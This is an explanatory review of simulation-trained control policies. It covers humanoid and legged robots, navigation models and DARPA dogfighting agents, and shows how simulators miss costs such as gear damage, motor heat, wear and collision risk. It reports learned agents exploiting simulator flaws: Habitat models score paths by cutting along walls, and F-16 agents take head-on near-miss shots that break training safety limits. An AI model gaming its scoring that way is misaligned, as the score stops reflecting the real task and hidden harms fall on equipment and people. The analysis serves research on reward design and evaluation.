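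A similar doubt applies to *FALCON* (2025), which trained a humanoid robot to work with heavy loads. In a simulator that capped joint torque but ignored heat, the policy carried more than 3 kg in each hand. On the real robot, the wrist motors overheated quickly, which made it hard to carry more than about 2 kg per arm. A torque cap doesn't account for how long a motor can sustain that torque, and short efforts such as pulling a cart still worked. The simulator clearly overestimated the payload. But the comparison used the same policy in both places, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained to avoid heat would have managed 3 kg.

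### Broken knee gears

The best-known case of physical damage comes from a Google DeepMind project, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023). The team trained the Robotis OP3, a cheap humanoid robot 51 cm tall, in simulation to play one-against-one football. They found that highly dynamic gaits and kicks often put too much stress on the knees when a foot hit the ground or the ball, which broke the gears.

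The physics engine was already calculating these loads at the knee. But the simulated gears could not break, so the policy received no penalty for hard footfalls. It was also rewarded for forward speed and for moving quickly towards the ball, so the harder gaits may well have earned more reward. If so, training selected for those gaits rather than producing them by accident.

To reduce the damage, Haarnoja and colleagues penalised the policy for peaks in knee torque. The penalty applied only above 5 newton metres, roughly the twist from half a kilogram hanging at the end of a one-metre arm, and grew with the size and duration of each peak. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 newton metres, so peaks above the threshold probably came from impacts, and the policy could still use the motors' full strength without being penalised.

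With this penalty and a second term that rewarded upright posture, the policies "rarely broke knee gears". The paper doesn't give the number of breakages before or after the change, or the hours of play needed to work out a rate. The team also left the knee penalty out of its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), saying that real robots needed it. The account is believable because the team had to replace the gears, but it doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

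The final policy still walked fast, at 0.57 m/s on the real robot, compared with 0.20 m/s for the scripted gait supplied for the OP3. The paper doesn't compare how long knees last under the two gaits, which would be the natural way to measure the excess wear. The robots' performance also "degraded quickly over time", mainly because hip joints worked loose or position sensors lost their calibration, and the robots needed regular maintenance. The torque penalty covered only the knees, but hips on a low-cost robot might loosen under any controller, so the loosening can't be attributed to the training.

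Later humanoid projects report different amounts of damage. *ASAP* (2025) trained robots to perform agile whole-body movements and reports motor overheating and hardware failure during data collection, which left two Unitree G1 humanoids "broken to some extent". The paper doesn't separate the effects of heat, falls and impacts, and the researchers had asked for demanding movements. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) counted 38 falls, some on concrete, and the only damage was two failures from loose screws and glue. Its designers had built a light robot that could survive falls, but they still recommend simulating heat protection during training.

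### Why total torque can mislead

Each motor's heating depends on its squared torque, but adding up squared torque over the whole robot can give the wrong answer about heat, as a field study of the Unitree Go2-W, a quadruped with wheels for feet, shows. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) drove the robot at a commanded 1 m/s outdoors at about 28 °C, once with the manufacturer's controller and once with their own learned policy for flat ground. The first five rows of the table give average squared torque per motor, in N²m².

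| | Manufacturer's controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| Hottest motor | 84 °C after 34 minutes, then shutdown | Levelled off near 60 °C |

The learned policy was still running after 51 minutes, by which time the manufacturer's controller had shut down, even though the learned policy should have run about 15% hotter based on total motor load. A robot stops when any one motor gets too hot, so how long it runs depends on the load on the motor most prone to overheating.

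On the Go2-W that motor is in the hip. The legs cannot steer, and when the robot drives straight under the manufacturer's controller, they gradually spread outwards. This makes the hip motors work harder. The learned policy lifts each foot about twice a second and puts the wheel back in place, so the hips never resist a wide stance for long. The stepping moves much of the load to the thighs.

The hip motors also sit inside the body, where they cool poorly. Under the learned policy, the thigh motors carried nearly as much squared torque as the hips that had overheated, yet they stayed well below the limit. Measurements by Ségas and colleagues on the ordinary Go2 fit this explanation. For each degree above air temperature, a hip motor lost 0.079 watts directly to the air, while a thigh or calf motor lost 0.180 watts. The same torque therefore raises the temperature of some motors more than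 others, and a sum over joints does not account for the difference.

This comparison isn't evidence that a simulator's missing costs carry over into reality. The manufacturer hasn't published how its controller works, so outsiders can't tell whether training in a simulator shaped it. The cooler controller is the one known to have been trained in a simulator, and Matsuzawa and colleagues did not include temperature in its training. They had noticed where the heat collected and encouraged foot lifting indirectly, by penalizing uneven effort between the legs and abrupt changes in the commands. A policy can evidently run cool without a thermal model if its designers know which joint to protect.

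An earlier policy from the same study is more relevant to carry-over. The team trained it for rough terrain, also in simulation, and it kept its wheels on the ground nearly all the time. On the real robot, it concentrated load and heat in particular joints, much as the manufacturer's controller did, and couldn't run for long. The team kept it for use on stairs. The paper gives no temperatures for this policy, so the supporting evidence is only qualitative.

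### Wear over a working life

No published study appears to have run a simulation-trained policy for long enough to measure gearbox wear or structural fatigue. In the nearest test, *OpenRoACH* (2019) kept a small six-legged robot walking on a treadmill for more than 24 hours with a fixed gait that was pre-programmed rather than learned. Afterwards, the robot's body rode 16% to 27% lower and its front end tended to point down. A day of walking can evidently cause measurable wear in a light robot, but because the test used only one gait, it doesn't show how much of the sagging a gentler gait would have avoided.

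Recent work on learning and wear mostly addresses related problems rather than how fast a policy wears out a robot's joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) helps a robot keep moving after its joints have weakened. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to extend the life of the tools a robot handles. *SATA* (2025) comes closer by penalising a running "fatigue" value for each joint, based on torque, which it presents as a way to prevent excessive wear. But this value is a proxy and would need to be checked against worn parts.

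The temperature studies can't fill this gap, because a hard footfall can load a gear for a few hundredths of a second, which is enough to break a tooth but adds almost nothing to the motor's average heating. A gait that keeps the motors cool may therefore still damage the gears. The temperature-aware policy of Qian and colleagues stepped more often than the baseline with about the same peak force on the ground, so at the same speed its legs absorbed more impacts per kilometre. Its lower joint torques may more than offset this, but nobody has measured the effect on the gears. Müller and colleagues reduced impacts directly by rewarding softer footfalls, which made their robot Olaf's steps 13.5 decibels quieter. They expect the robot to last longer as a result but haven't tested this yet.

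## Does a simulator that predicts success also reveal hidden costs?

Overheating takes minutes to show on a real robot and wear may take months, so developers compare most policies in simulation and run only a few on hardware. They then need to know whether the policy that scores best in simulation is also best on a real robot. A common check is to correlate simulated scores with real ones, and several simulators published in 2026 do well on it. But these checks mostly measure task success, so a simulator can pass them while failing to predict overheated motors or hard impacts.

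### Shortcuts along the wall

The check comes from a study of Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to find their way around scanned buildings. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether the ranking from a 2019 Habitat competition would have held on real robots. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, then scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. A LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, could then attempt the same routes in the real room as a simulated one did in the scanned copy.

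The team trained nine navigation models, which differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each model drove five routes in each layout, three times in the real room and three times in the virtual one, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also rewarded short routes.

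With settings close to the competition's, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was that a virtual robot in Habitat slid along a wall when it hit one, instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even where that line cut through the wall. The models had learned to exploit this, and some of their paths were measured as shorter than the best possible route. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact, so the shortcut failed.

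To measure how well the simulator predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues used the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC):

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here sᵢ is model i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are their averages over all models. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value of +1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means models with higher simulated scores do worse in reality.

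The coefficient was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. The team then kept the models fixed and tested 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. It also reduced the number of model pairs whose SPL ranking in simulation was the reverse of their ranking in reality, from 9 of 36 to 5.

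Two models that estimated depth from camera images illustrate the change. Under the original settings, the model trained with sliding had a higher SPL than the other, 0.80 to 0.75. It scored lower than the other with sliding switched off, 0.44 to 0.58, and on the robot, 0.58 to 0.66.

The improved coefficient of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, because the team picked the settings using the same real runs from which it calculated the coefficient. This favoured lucky errors, as training does when it picks the highest-scoring policy. The estimate is also imprecise. With only nine models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Still, the improvement is unlikely to be all luck, because switching off the sliding removed a fault that the team had independently identified.

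The coefficient could reveal the sliding because sliding made real robots fail. Suppose a robot had no bump sensors and a body smooth enough to scrape its way round a corner. It would reach the goal in simulation and in reality, and the coefficient for success could be high while the robot wore away its casing and the wall. Kadian and colleagues capped each run at 40 collisions to protect the LoCoBot, but they didn't report collision counts, so their study can't show which models hit the walls most.

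### Robot arms in 2026

Researchers now apply the same check to robot arms, often with *vision-language-action* policies. These are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 for its simulated scenes. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched a real leaderboard, and the correlation improved with more trials.

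The coefficient can be high even when simulated and real scores differ. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, but the comparison between policies still held. That is good enough for choosing a policy, but not for promising a customer a success rate. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a simulator with a low coefficient is problematic even if real performance is high on average, because improvements in simulation then give little guidance about how the robot will perform.

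X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the correlation between simulated and real success can depend on the choice of tasks. The company copied eight tasks from a real-robot benchmark into its simulator, then tested one policy in simulation and in reality. The policy had been trained only on real demonstrations. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precise control lowered it to 0.74. In one of those three, placing a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. When a simulated attempt failed, the legs of the glasses could fold, which left the policy in a situation it couldn't handle.

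These coefficients are computed across tasks for a single policy, so they measure whether the tasks that are hard for this policy in reality are also hard for it in simulation. They can't establish whether the better of two policies in reality would also do better in simulation, which the Habitat coefficient was meant to measure.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines that question for three simulators. It compares five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instructions, or the objects used. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real success, which is the Pearson correlation of the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

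| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Changed wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking of policies exactly when the wording changed, but its ranking had no relation to the real one when the appearance changed. The comparison covers five policies, with only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and change, so single entries in the table are noisy. Even so, how well a simulator ranks policies under one kind of change is weak evidence of how well it ranks them under another.

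On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced the policies' performance most, followed by changes in layout, and REALM reproduced this order. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in the real world. Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from REALM raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. But with twenty demonstrations per task, the failure patterns matched less well than with none.

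This is a more demanding test than a single overall ranking, but it still measures damage as a drop in the success rate. If a policy grips twice as hard when the lights dim and still completes the task, these figures don't change.

### Perfect agreement on success, none on force

The following numbers are invented. Four policies perform the same task in a simulator and on a robot. An evaluator records each policy's success rate and peak contact force, in newtons, in both places.

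| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Force in simulation | Force in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| F | 80% | 70% | 20 | 50 |
| G | 90% | 80% | 10 | 40 |

Real success is always 10 points below simulated success, so the coefficient for success is exactly 1. For force, the simulated values differ from their average of 25 by +15, +5, −5 and −15. The real values differ from their average of 35 by −5, −15, +15 and +5. The two differences multiply to −75 for each policy, for a total of −300. The squared differences add up to 500 in each column, so the coefficient is −300 / √(500 × 500) = −0.6.

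In simulation, G is the most successful policy and the gentlest. On the robot, it is still the most successful, but it hits with twice the force of E. An evaluator who recorded only success would see a perfect correlation between simulated and real results and have no reason to investigate further.

Policies with similar success rates can differ greatly in how they move. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) measured the movements of several policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks. The policy with the highest success rate was best on only 34 of 104 other comparisons, such as smoothness, path length and collisions. On a box-packing task, two policies succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, but the more successful one moved its grippers 2.7 times as far and had four times the jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). On a stacking task, two policies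 with success rates of 4% and 6% hit their own arms 23.6 and 2.0 times per episode, respectively.

Evaluators can't use one cost as a proxy for another either. Human operators served as the reference policy in these tests. The learned policies had lower gripper jerk than the humans in 26 of 48 comparisons, but they collided with themselves more often. An evaluator who checked only smoothness would have rated many of the policies gentler than the humans.

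A success rate also doesn't show how many retries a policy needed. X Square Robot's policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but the difference in effort was much larger than those rates suggest. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in a typical run. Here the simulator exaggerated the effort. If it had understated the effort instead, a policy could look efficient in simulation and then need many retries in reality. *HyperSim* (2026) offers a simple partial remedy, which is to report success at the first attempt separately from success within three.

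### Computing the coefficient for a cost

The formula works for any quantity that an evaluator can record in both simulation and reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies it to a self-driving car. It replays two seconds of a recorded drive, lets the policy drive the simulated car for eight more, and compares the outcome with the real drive. The quantities compared include the car's average distance from the lane centre and its distance from the nearest other road user. Both correlated highly with their real values, so a simulator can sometimes predict more than success.

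For motor heat, the evaluator would run the same set of policies in simulation and on the robot, with the same task, payload, duration and starting motor temperature. On the robot, the evaluator records each motor's temperature rise. Many simulators don't model temperature, but they do calculate torque. The evaluator can use average squared torque as a proxy and correlate it with the measured temperature rise, because changing the units of one variable or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation. The evaluator has to calculate this correlation separately for each motor, since equal torque heats some motors more than others.

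If the simulator returns the same value for every policy, such as zero collisions or a fixed temperature, the coefficient is undefined because its denominator is zero. Evaluators should report that result as "not measured" instead of using the coefficient for success. They should also report the average difference between simulated and real costs when both have the same units, because a simulator that underestimates every impact by a factor of ten can still have a coefficient of 1.

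The choice of policies also matters, because if they all move in much the same way, the differences in cost are mostly noise. A useful set would include some policies trained with a penalty for the cost and some trained without it, to cover both careful and careless behaviour.

*NeuronsGym* (2023), an older study, has enough paired measurements to try this. It trained a wheeled robot in simulation to reach five goals in an arena with obstacles, and recorded both success and the share of the distance the robot travelled without touching anything. That share falls the farther a robot scrapes along a wall, whereas a collision count can record the whole scrape as a single event.

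In a test with 20 trials, a policy trained in a basic simulator reached all its goals in simulation and 90% of them in reality. Better models of the robot's motion and its laser sensor raised real success to 100%, but a large gap in contact remained. The improved simulator put the contact-free share of travel at 80%, but it was 51% on the real robot, up from 38% before the improvements. Contact wasn't a missing cost, since the training reward penalized collisions, yet the simulator still greatly underestimated it.

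The study also compared five ways of preparing a policy for transfer, at three levels of difficulty. Every policy reached every goal in both simulation and reality, so a coefficient for success can't be calculated. For the contact-free share, the coefficients calculated from the published values are −0.09, 0.36 and 0.98 at the three levels. With five policies and two trials of each per level, this spread could easily be due to chance. But an evaluator who had tested only the hardest level would have concluded that the simulator predicted contact almost perfectly.

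### A learned simulator with no falls in its data

A simulator trained on recordings of a robot, rather than built from hand-written physics, has little basis for predicting events missing from those recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) shows the consequences for the four-legged robot ANYmal D.

The audit trained three simulators on 200 seconds of recorded trotting, and they were accurate on parts of the recording held back from training. But the recording contained no falls, and the simulators almost never predicted one. The policies trained inside them fell in all 80 episodes when tested in a separate simulator, a physics model the author had built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. A policy released by the original system's developers fell there in only 1 of 80 episodes, so the physics model was not impossibly hard to walk in. No real robot was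 involved, and the original recording also came from a simulation.

The simulated scores pointed the wrong way. The three failing policies had imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' own simulator scored only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of the physics episodes. (Each score comes from a different simulator, so the four numbers are only roughly comparable.)

Two measurements help explain the falls. In simulation, the failing policies produced states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did. And when given the true history leading up to a fall in the physics model, the learned simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

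More accurate short-range predictions didn't ensure that a simulator produced working policies. The audit fine-tuned 18 copies of the developers' simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that walked. A more useful check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each simulator and measure how well it followed its commands. Ranking the original and its 18 copies this way gave a correlation of 0.79 with how well their own policies walked. Because the copies all came from the same simulator, though, the check may only have measured how far each had drifted from the original.

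The audit's own score was also misleading in an earlier comparison of nine simulators. The two most damaged simulators ranked third and fourth because their policies stood still and so never fell. The author then introduced a walking score that gives almost no credit for standing still.

Motor heat would be harder to detect than a fall. The learned simulators describe the robot with 45 numbers, which cover the motion and tilt of its body and the angle, speed and torque of each joint, but not temperature. Even recordings from a real robot with overheating motors would therefore omit the heat, unless engineers added temperature to the state or estimated it from the recorded torques.

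## Did dogfighting agents keep their simulator habits in real aircraft?

The agents (trained policies) probably kept some of their simulator habits, but the published record covers little beyond what pilots noticed. In 2020, agents flying simulated F-16s learned to charge straight at their opponents, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision. The US Air Force began flying such agents in a real jet in December 2022. Engineers added safety rules first, and in the dogfights of 2023 the aircraft came no closer than about 2,000 feet. One company reports that its agent still closed on its target too aggressively. Outsiders can't check the effects that a simulator is most likely to leave out, because nobody has published load factors, fatigue or fuel use from these flights.

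### A gun that did most damage at 500 feet

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered, and the final took place in August 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues built the arena at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022).

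Each fight set two simulated F-16s against each other, using a flight model from the open-source simulator JSBSim. The agents sent stick, rudder and throttle commands up to 50 times per second. They received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without the noise or gaps of real sensor data. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic.

The simulator had no bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that an aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone in front of its nose. The cone was 2° wide, which makes it about 17 feet across at a distance of 500 feet and 105 feet across at 3,000. Between those two distances, the damage per second at d feet was

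D = (3000 − d) / 2500

and outside them it was zero. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Share of a full head-on pass if the agent breaks off here |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 100% |

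The last column follows from the formula if the two aircraft approach nose to nose at a constant speed and the target stays in the cone throughout. An agent that breaks off at b feet does ((3000 − b) / 2500)² of the possible damage, so it gives up 36% of that damage by breaking off at 1,000 feet and 84% at 2,000 feet.

The damage rate peaked at 500 feet, the closest that US pilots may come to each other in training. It dropped to zero inside 500 feet, so the score didn't directly reward near misses. But at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft 500 feet apart meet in 0.28 seconds. The score favoured holding a head-on shot for as long as possible, which led to near misses.

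Nothing in the published rules discouraged these habits. Pope and colleagues don't list a collision among the events that ended a fight. The simulator also left out the safety "bubble" that training standards put around each aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

### What Lockheed's rewards charged for

Lockheed Martin's team finished second and published its rewards, which show what costs the team included. The agent consisted of four neural networks: three policies that could fly the aircraft and a selector that switched between them up to ten times per second. The control-zone policy was for settling behind the opponent, in the region where the opponent can't shake off a pursuer. The two shooter policies, one aggressive and one conservative, were for scoring gun hits.

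| Behaviour | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies and selector |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the opponent | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Being hit | Charged | Charged |
| Flying too low | Charged | Charged |
| Pointing the nose at the opponent | Rewarded from behind | Rewarded from any side |
| Closing in from behind | Rewarded | No effect |
| Overshooting from behind | Charged | No effect |
| Passing too close head-on | No effect | No effect |
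| High load factor | No effect | No effect |
| Burning fuel | No effect | No effect |

The shooters' aiming reward did not depend on which way the opponent was facing. Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The penalty for being hit discouraged head-on passes, where the opponent could shoot back, but evidently not enough to prevent them.

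None of the agent's policies lost reward for passing close to an opponent head-on. The penalty for overshooting resembles a separation rule, but only the control-zone policy had it, and its formula applies it only when the agent is in the half of the airspace behind the opponent.

The penalty for low altitude was more conservative, reaching half strength at 1,300 feet and nearly full strength by 1,200, so it encouraged policies to pull up well before the hard deck. Every policy had this penalty because the simulator treated descending to 1,000 feet as fatal.

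Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, had a similar experience with altitude. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that in earlier rounds its agents had hit the hard deck almost 50% of the time when defending. The team then worked to eliminate these losses. In the final, a human pilot took the last fight down to the hard deck, and Heron's agent stayed above it. The simulator enforced this altitude limit but not the separation limit, and ignoring the separation limit became part of the winning tactic.

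Lockheed's rewards discouraged shots from very close range, whether or not the team intended it. The reward for a hit faded below about 1,000 feet and fell to less than 2% of its full value at 800 feet, although the simulator counted damage down to 500 feet. In the final between the two companies, Lockheed's agent tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and set up its next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect this happened because they had trained their agent with ten times the normal health, which made early damage less urgent. The fading reward seems at least as good an explanation. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits than Heron's, but from farther away, and lost 16 to 4.

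The tournament thus selected among agents a second time, after the selection that took place during training. The agent that pressed on to closer range beat the one that broke off earlier and advanced to face the human pilot. Heron hasn't published its rewards, so we can't tell whether they penalized getting close to the opponent.

### Five fights against a pilot

Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, and won 5–0. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. According to the Center for Public Integrity, most of the fights ended quickly at the merge, when two aircraft first pass each other, and Banger never fired a shot. In a separate match, Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same instructor course.

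The agents had advantages that a real fight would not give them. They knew exactly where the opponent was, and they could hold their aim precisely, which mattered a great deal because the cone was so narrow. The simulator also left out the physical effects of high g for both sides, since Banger sat in an ordinary chair and wore a virtual-reality headset.

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft were "violating routinely" the training limits on separation and gun angle. The gun-angle limit forbids shots at more than 135°, apparently measured from the target's tail, which rules out most attacks from the front. If a human in the same simulator also broke the rules, the habit can't come purely from reinforcement learning. It came partly from the contest, where breaking the rules had no consequence.

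Banger thought the agent took more advantage of this than he could. He told Aviation Week that training rules build habits, so he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, "and the AI would exploit that". That would mean the agent broke the limits more than the human reference policy did, but nobody has published how often each side broke them.

Aviation Week argues that the limits exist to make training safe and would not apply in a war. Banger himself said that against a single enemy he would love an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot. On this view, the agents had learned good tactics that only look reckless by peacetime standards.

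The reply is partly right, but the 500-foot rule is also useful in combat. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, and the engine may suck in metal. The published damage model contains no debris, so Falco's tactic won without that risk. Pope and colleagues also seem to doubt such tactics. They recommend their own agent for situations "where self-preservation is paramount" and aggressive nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible.

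How much the collision risk of a head-on attack matters depends on the price of the aircraft. For a crewed fighter, a modest chance of collision could outweigh the gain from a better shot. It might not for a cheap drone that can be sacrificed to destroy an enemy fighter. Some owners would therefore accept the tactic in real combat and others only in a simulator, and the 5–0 score doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable for a particular aircraft.

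Training for the score may also have made Falco's control smoother. Heron credited Falco's aim to smooth control. Falco sent about 10 commands per second, while Heron believed many rivals were sending 50. Jerky movements would have swung the nose out of the cone. Smoother commands probably also mean less work for the actuators that move the control surfaces, although the contest did not count that.

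### Did the simulator limit g?

The simulator's physics may have kept the agents from overstressing the airframe, even though none of Lockheed's reward terms included load factor and the selector didn't receive the aircraft's accelerations as an input. The flight computer of a real F-16 limits how many g the pilot can pull, normally to about 9. If the simulated one did the same, an agent could not have overloaded the airframe, however much it gained by turning harder.

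The published descriptions of the contest don't say whether its JSBSim F-16 model had a load-factor limiter. *BVR Gym* (2024), which uses the same model, mentions built-in controllers that keep the unstable aircraft steady, but such controllers don't necessarily cap its load factor.

The best evidence comes from Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later ran DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, to which the trials were a prelude. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports him saying that the simulations in which AI consistently beat human pilots had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". Engineers added such rules before the live flights. This suggests that the model had no limiter, or one that was too weak. However, Hefron may have been describing simulations later than the 2020 contest, and the magazine gives no load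 factors.

Even a perfect limiter would only have prevented single overloads, and metal fatigue also builds up from repeated hard turns below the limit. An agent that pulled 8.9 g at every opportunity would have obeyed the limiter and still worn out the airframe quickly. Lockheed's agent had no reward term for fatigue below any limit, so that fatigue was a missing cost. It is unknown whether the agent could also exceed the structural limit.

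The simulator tracked fuel, but Lockheed's rewards did not penalize the agent for burning it. Fights lasted at most five minutes, so the agent was also unlikely to run out. It therefore had little reason to save fuel for the flight home.

### Agents in a real F-16

In December 2022 DARPA moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory as the developers whose agents flew it. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, Falco's developer, in 2021, but no published account says that Falco flew a real jet.

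In these first flights, the agents flew real aircraft against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that the agents also had to stay within real airspace boundaries. Hefron said the tests ran into no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't describe.

Fights against a human pilot in another F-16 followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed. At that speed they were just over a second from meeting. Even so, 2,000 feet is 20 times the distance of Falco's closest passes in the simulator, and an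 agent that always broke off at that distance would have given up most of its score under the contest's damage formula.

Several safeguards reduced the risk of an accident. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) describes safety rules that the developers coded for the agents. The aircraft also has its own "safety trips", which date from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that these monitor more than 200 limits, and that when the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental software, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a human. Safety pilots on board could also switch the agent off, but never needed to during the dogfights.

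According to a DARPA video, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, took trust in the programme to mean following such norms. He added that some of the agents' behaviour differed from what the testers had expected, but he didn't describe it.

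Officials refused to say who won the dogfights, citing national security. Without the results, readers can't estimate how much the simulator's missing costs had helped the agents. If head-on attacks and overloads had been winning the agents fights in simulation, their win rate should have dropped when the rules banned both. The size of the drop would show how strongly the simulator had rewarded the forbidden behaviour.

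### An agent that closed too fast

Shield AI has published more about its agent than the government has. In *Autonomy for the World*, Chris Graham, the company's lead machine-learning engineer on the project, says the conditions for breaking off a fight included dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both limits were stricter than in the 2020 contest, where the floor was 1,000 feet and damage peaked at a range of 500 feet.

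Before it could fly, the agent had to win more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it began at a disadvantage. Shield AI also measured the smoothness of the controls, the accuracy of the gun attacks and "G-loading efficiency". The G-loading metric is the only sign in the public record that anyone scored an X-62A agent on how hard it loaded the aircraft, but Shield AI gives neither a definition nor a result for it. It might well measure how much turning the agent got for each g rather than the wear on the wings.

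During early test flights, pilots found that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added this constraint to training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

This is the closest to a documented case of carry-over in air combat. The agent learned its approach in simulation and kept it in the real aircraft, and the approach improved after the engineers retrained the agent with a constraint. A reward for gun hits would plausibly favour a fast approach, but Shield AI hasn't published the reward.

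The evidence that the habit imposed a cost missing from the simulator is weaker. Pilots judged the approach by eye, and Shield AI gives no closing speeds or miss distances from before and after the change. The constraint also improved the agent's aim, so the fast approach had been hurting the task itself. Much of the problem may therefore have been an ordinary reality gap. The pilots complained about both the danger and the poor shooting, and Shield AI doesn't separate the two.

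If an agent had shot well but worn out the wings, the same pilots might have felt the heavier load in a single turn, but they could hardly have felt fatigue building up in the wings over hundreds of flights.

### A clean record from a pilot who tried to break the rules

A clean safety record can reveal little about whoever is flying the aircraft, as a separate set of X-62A flights shows. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested software that sits between the pilot and the aircraft and enforces limits on g, altitude and position. The software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft switched to a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. While that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft well within its limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until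 it overrides the pilot completely.

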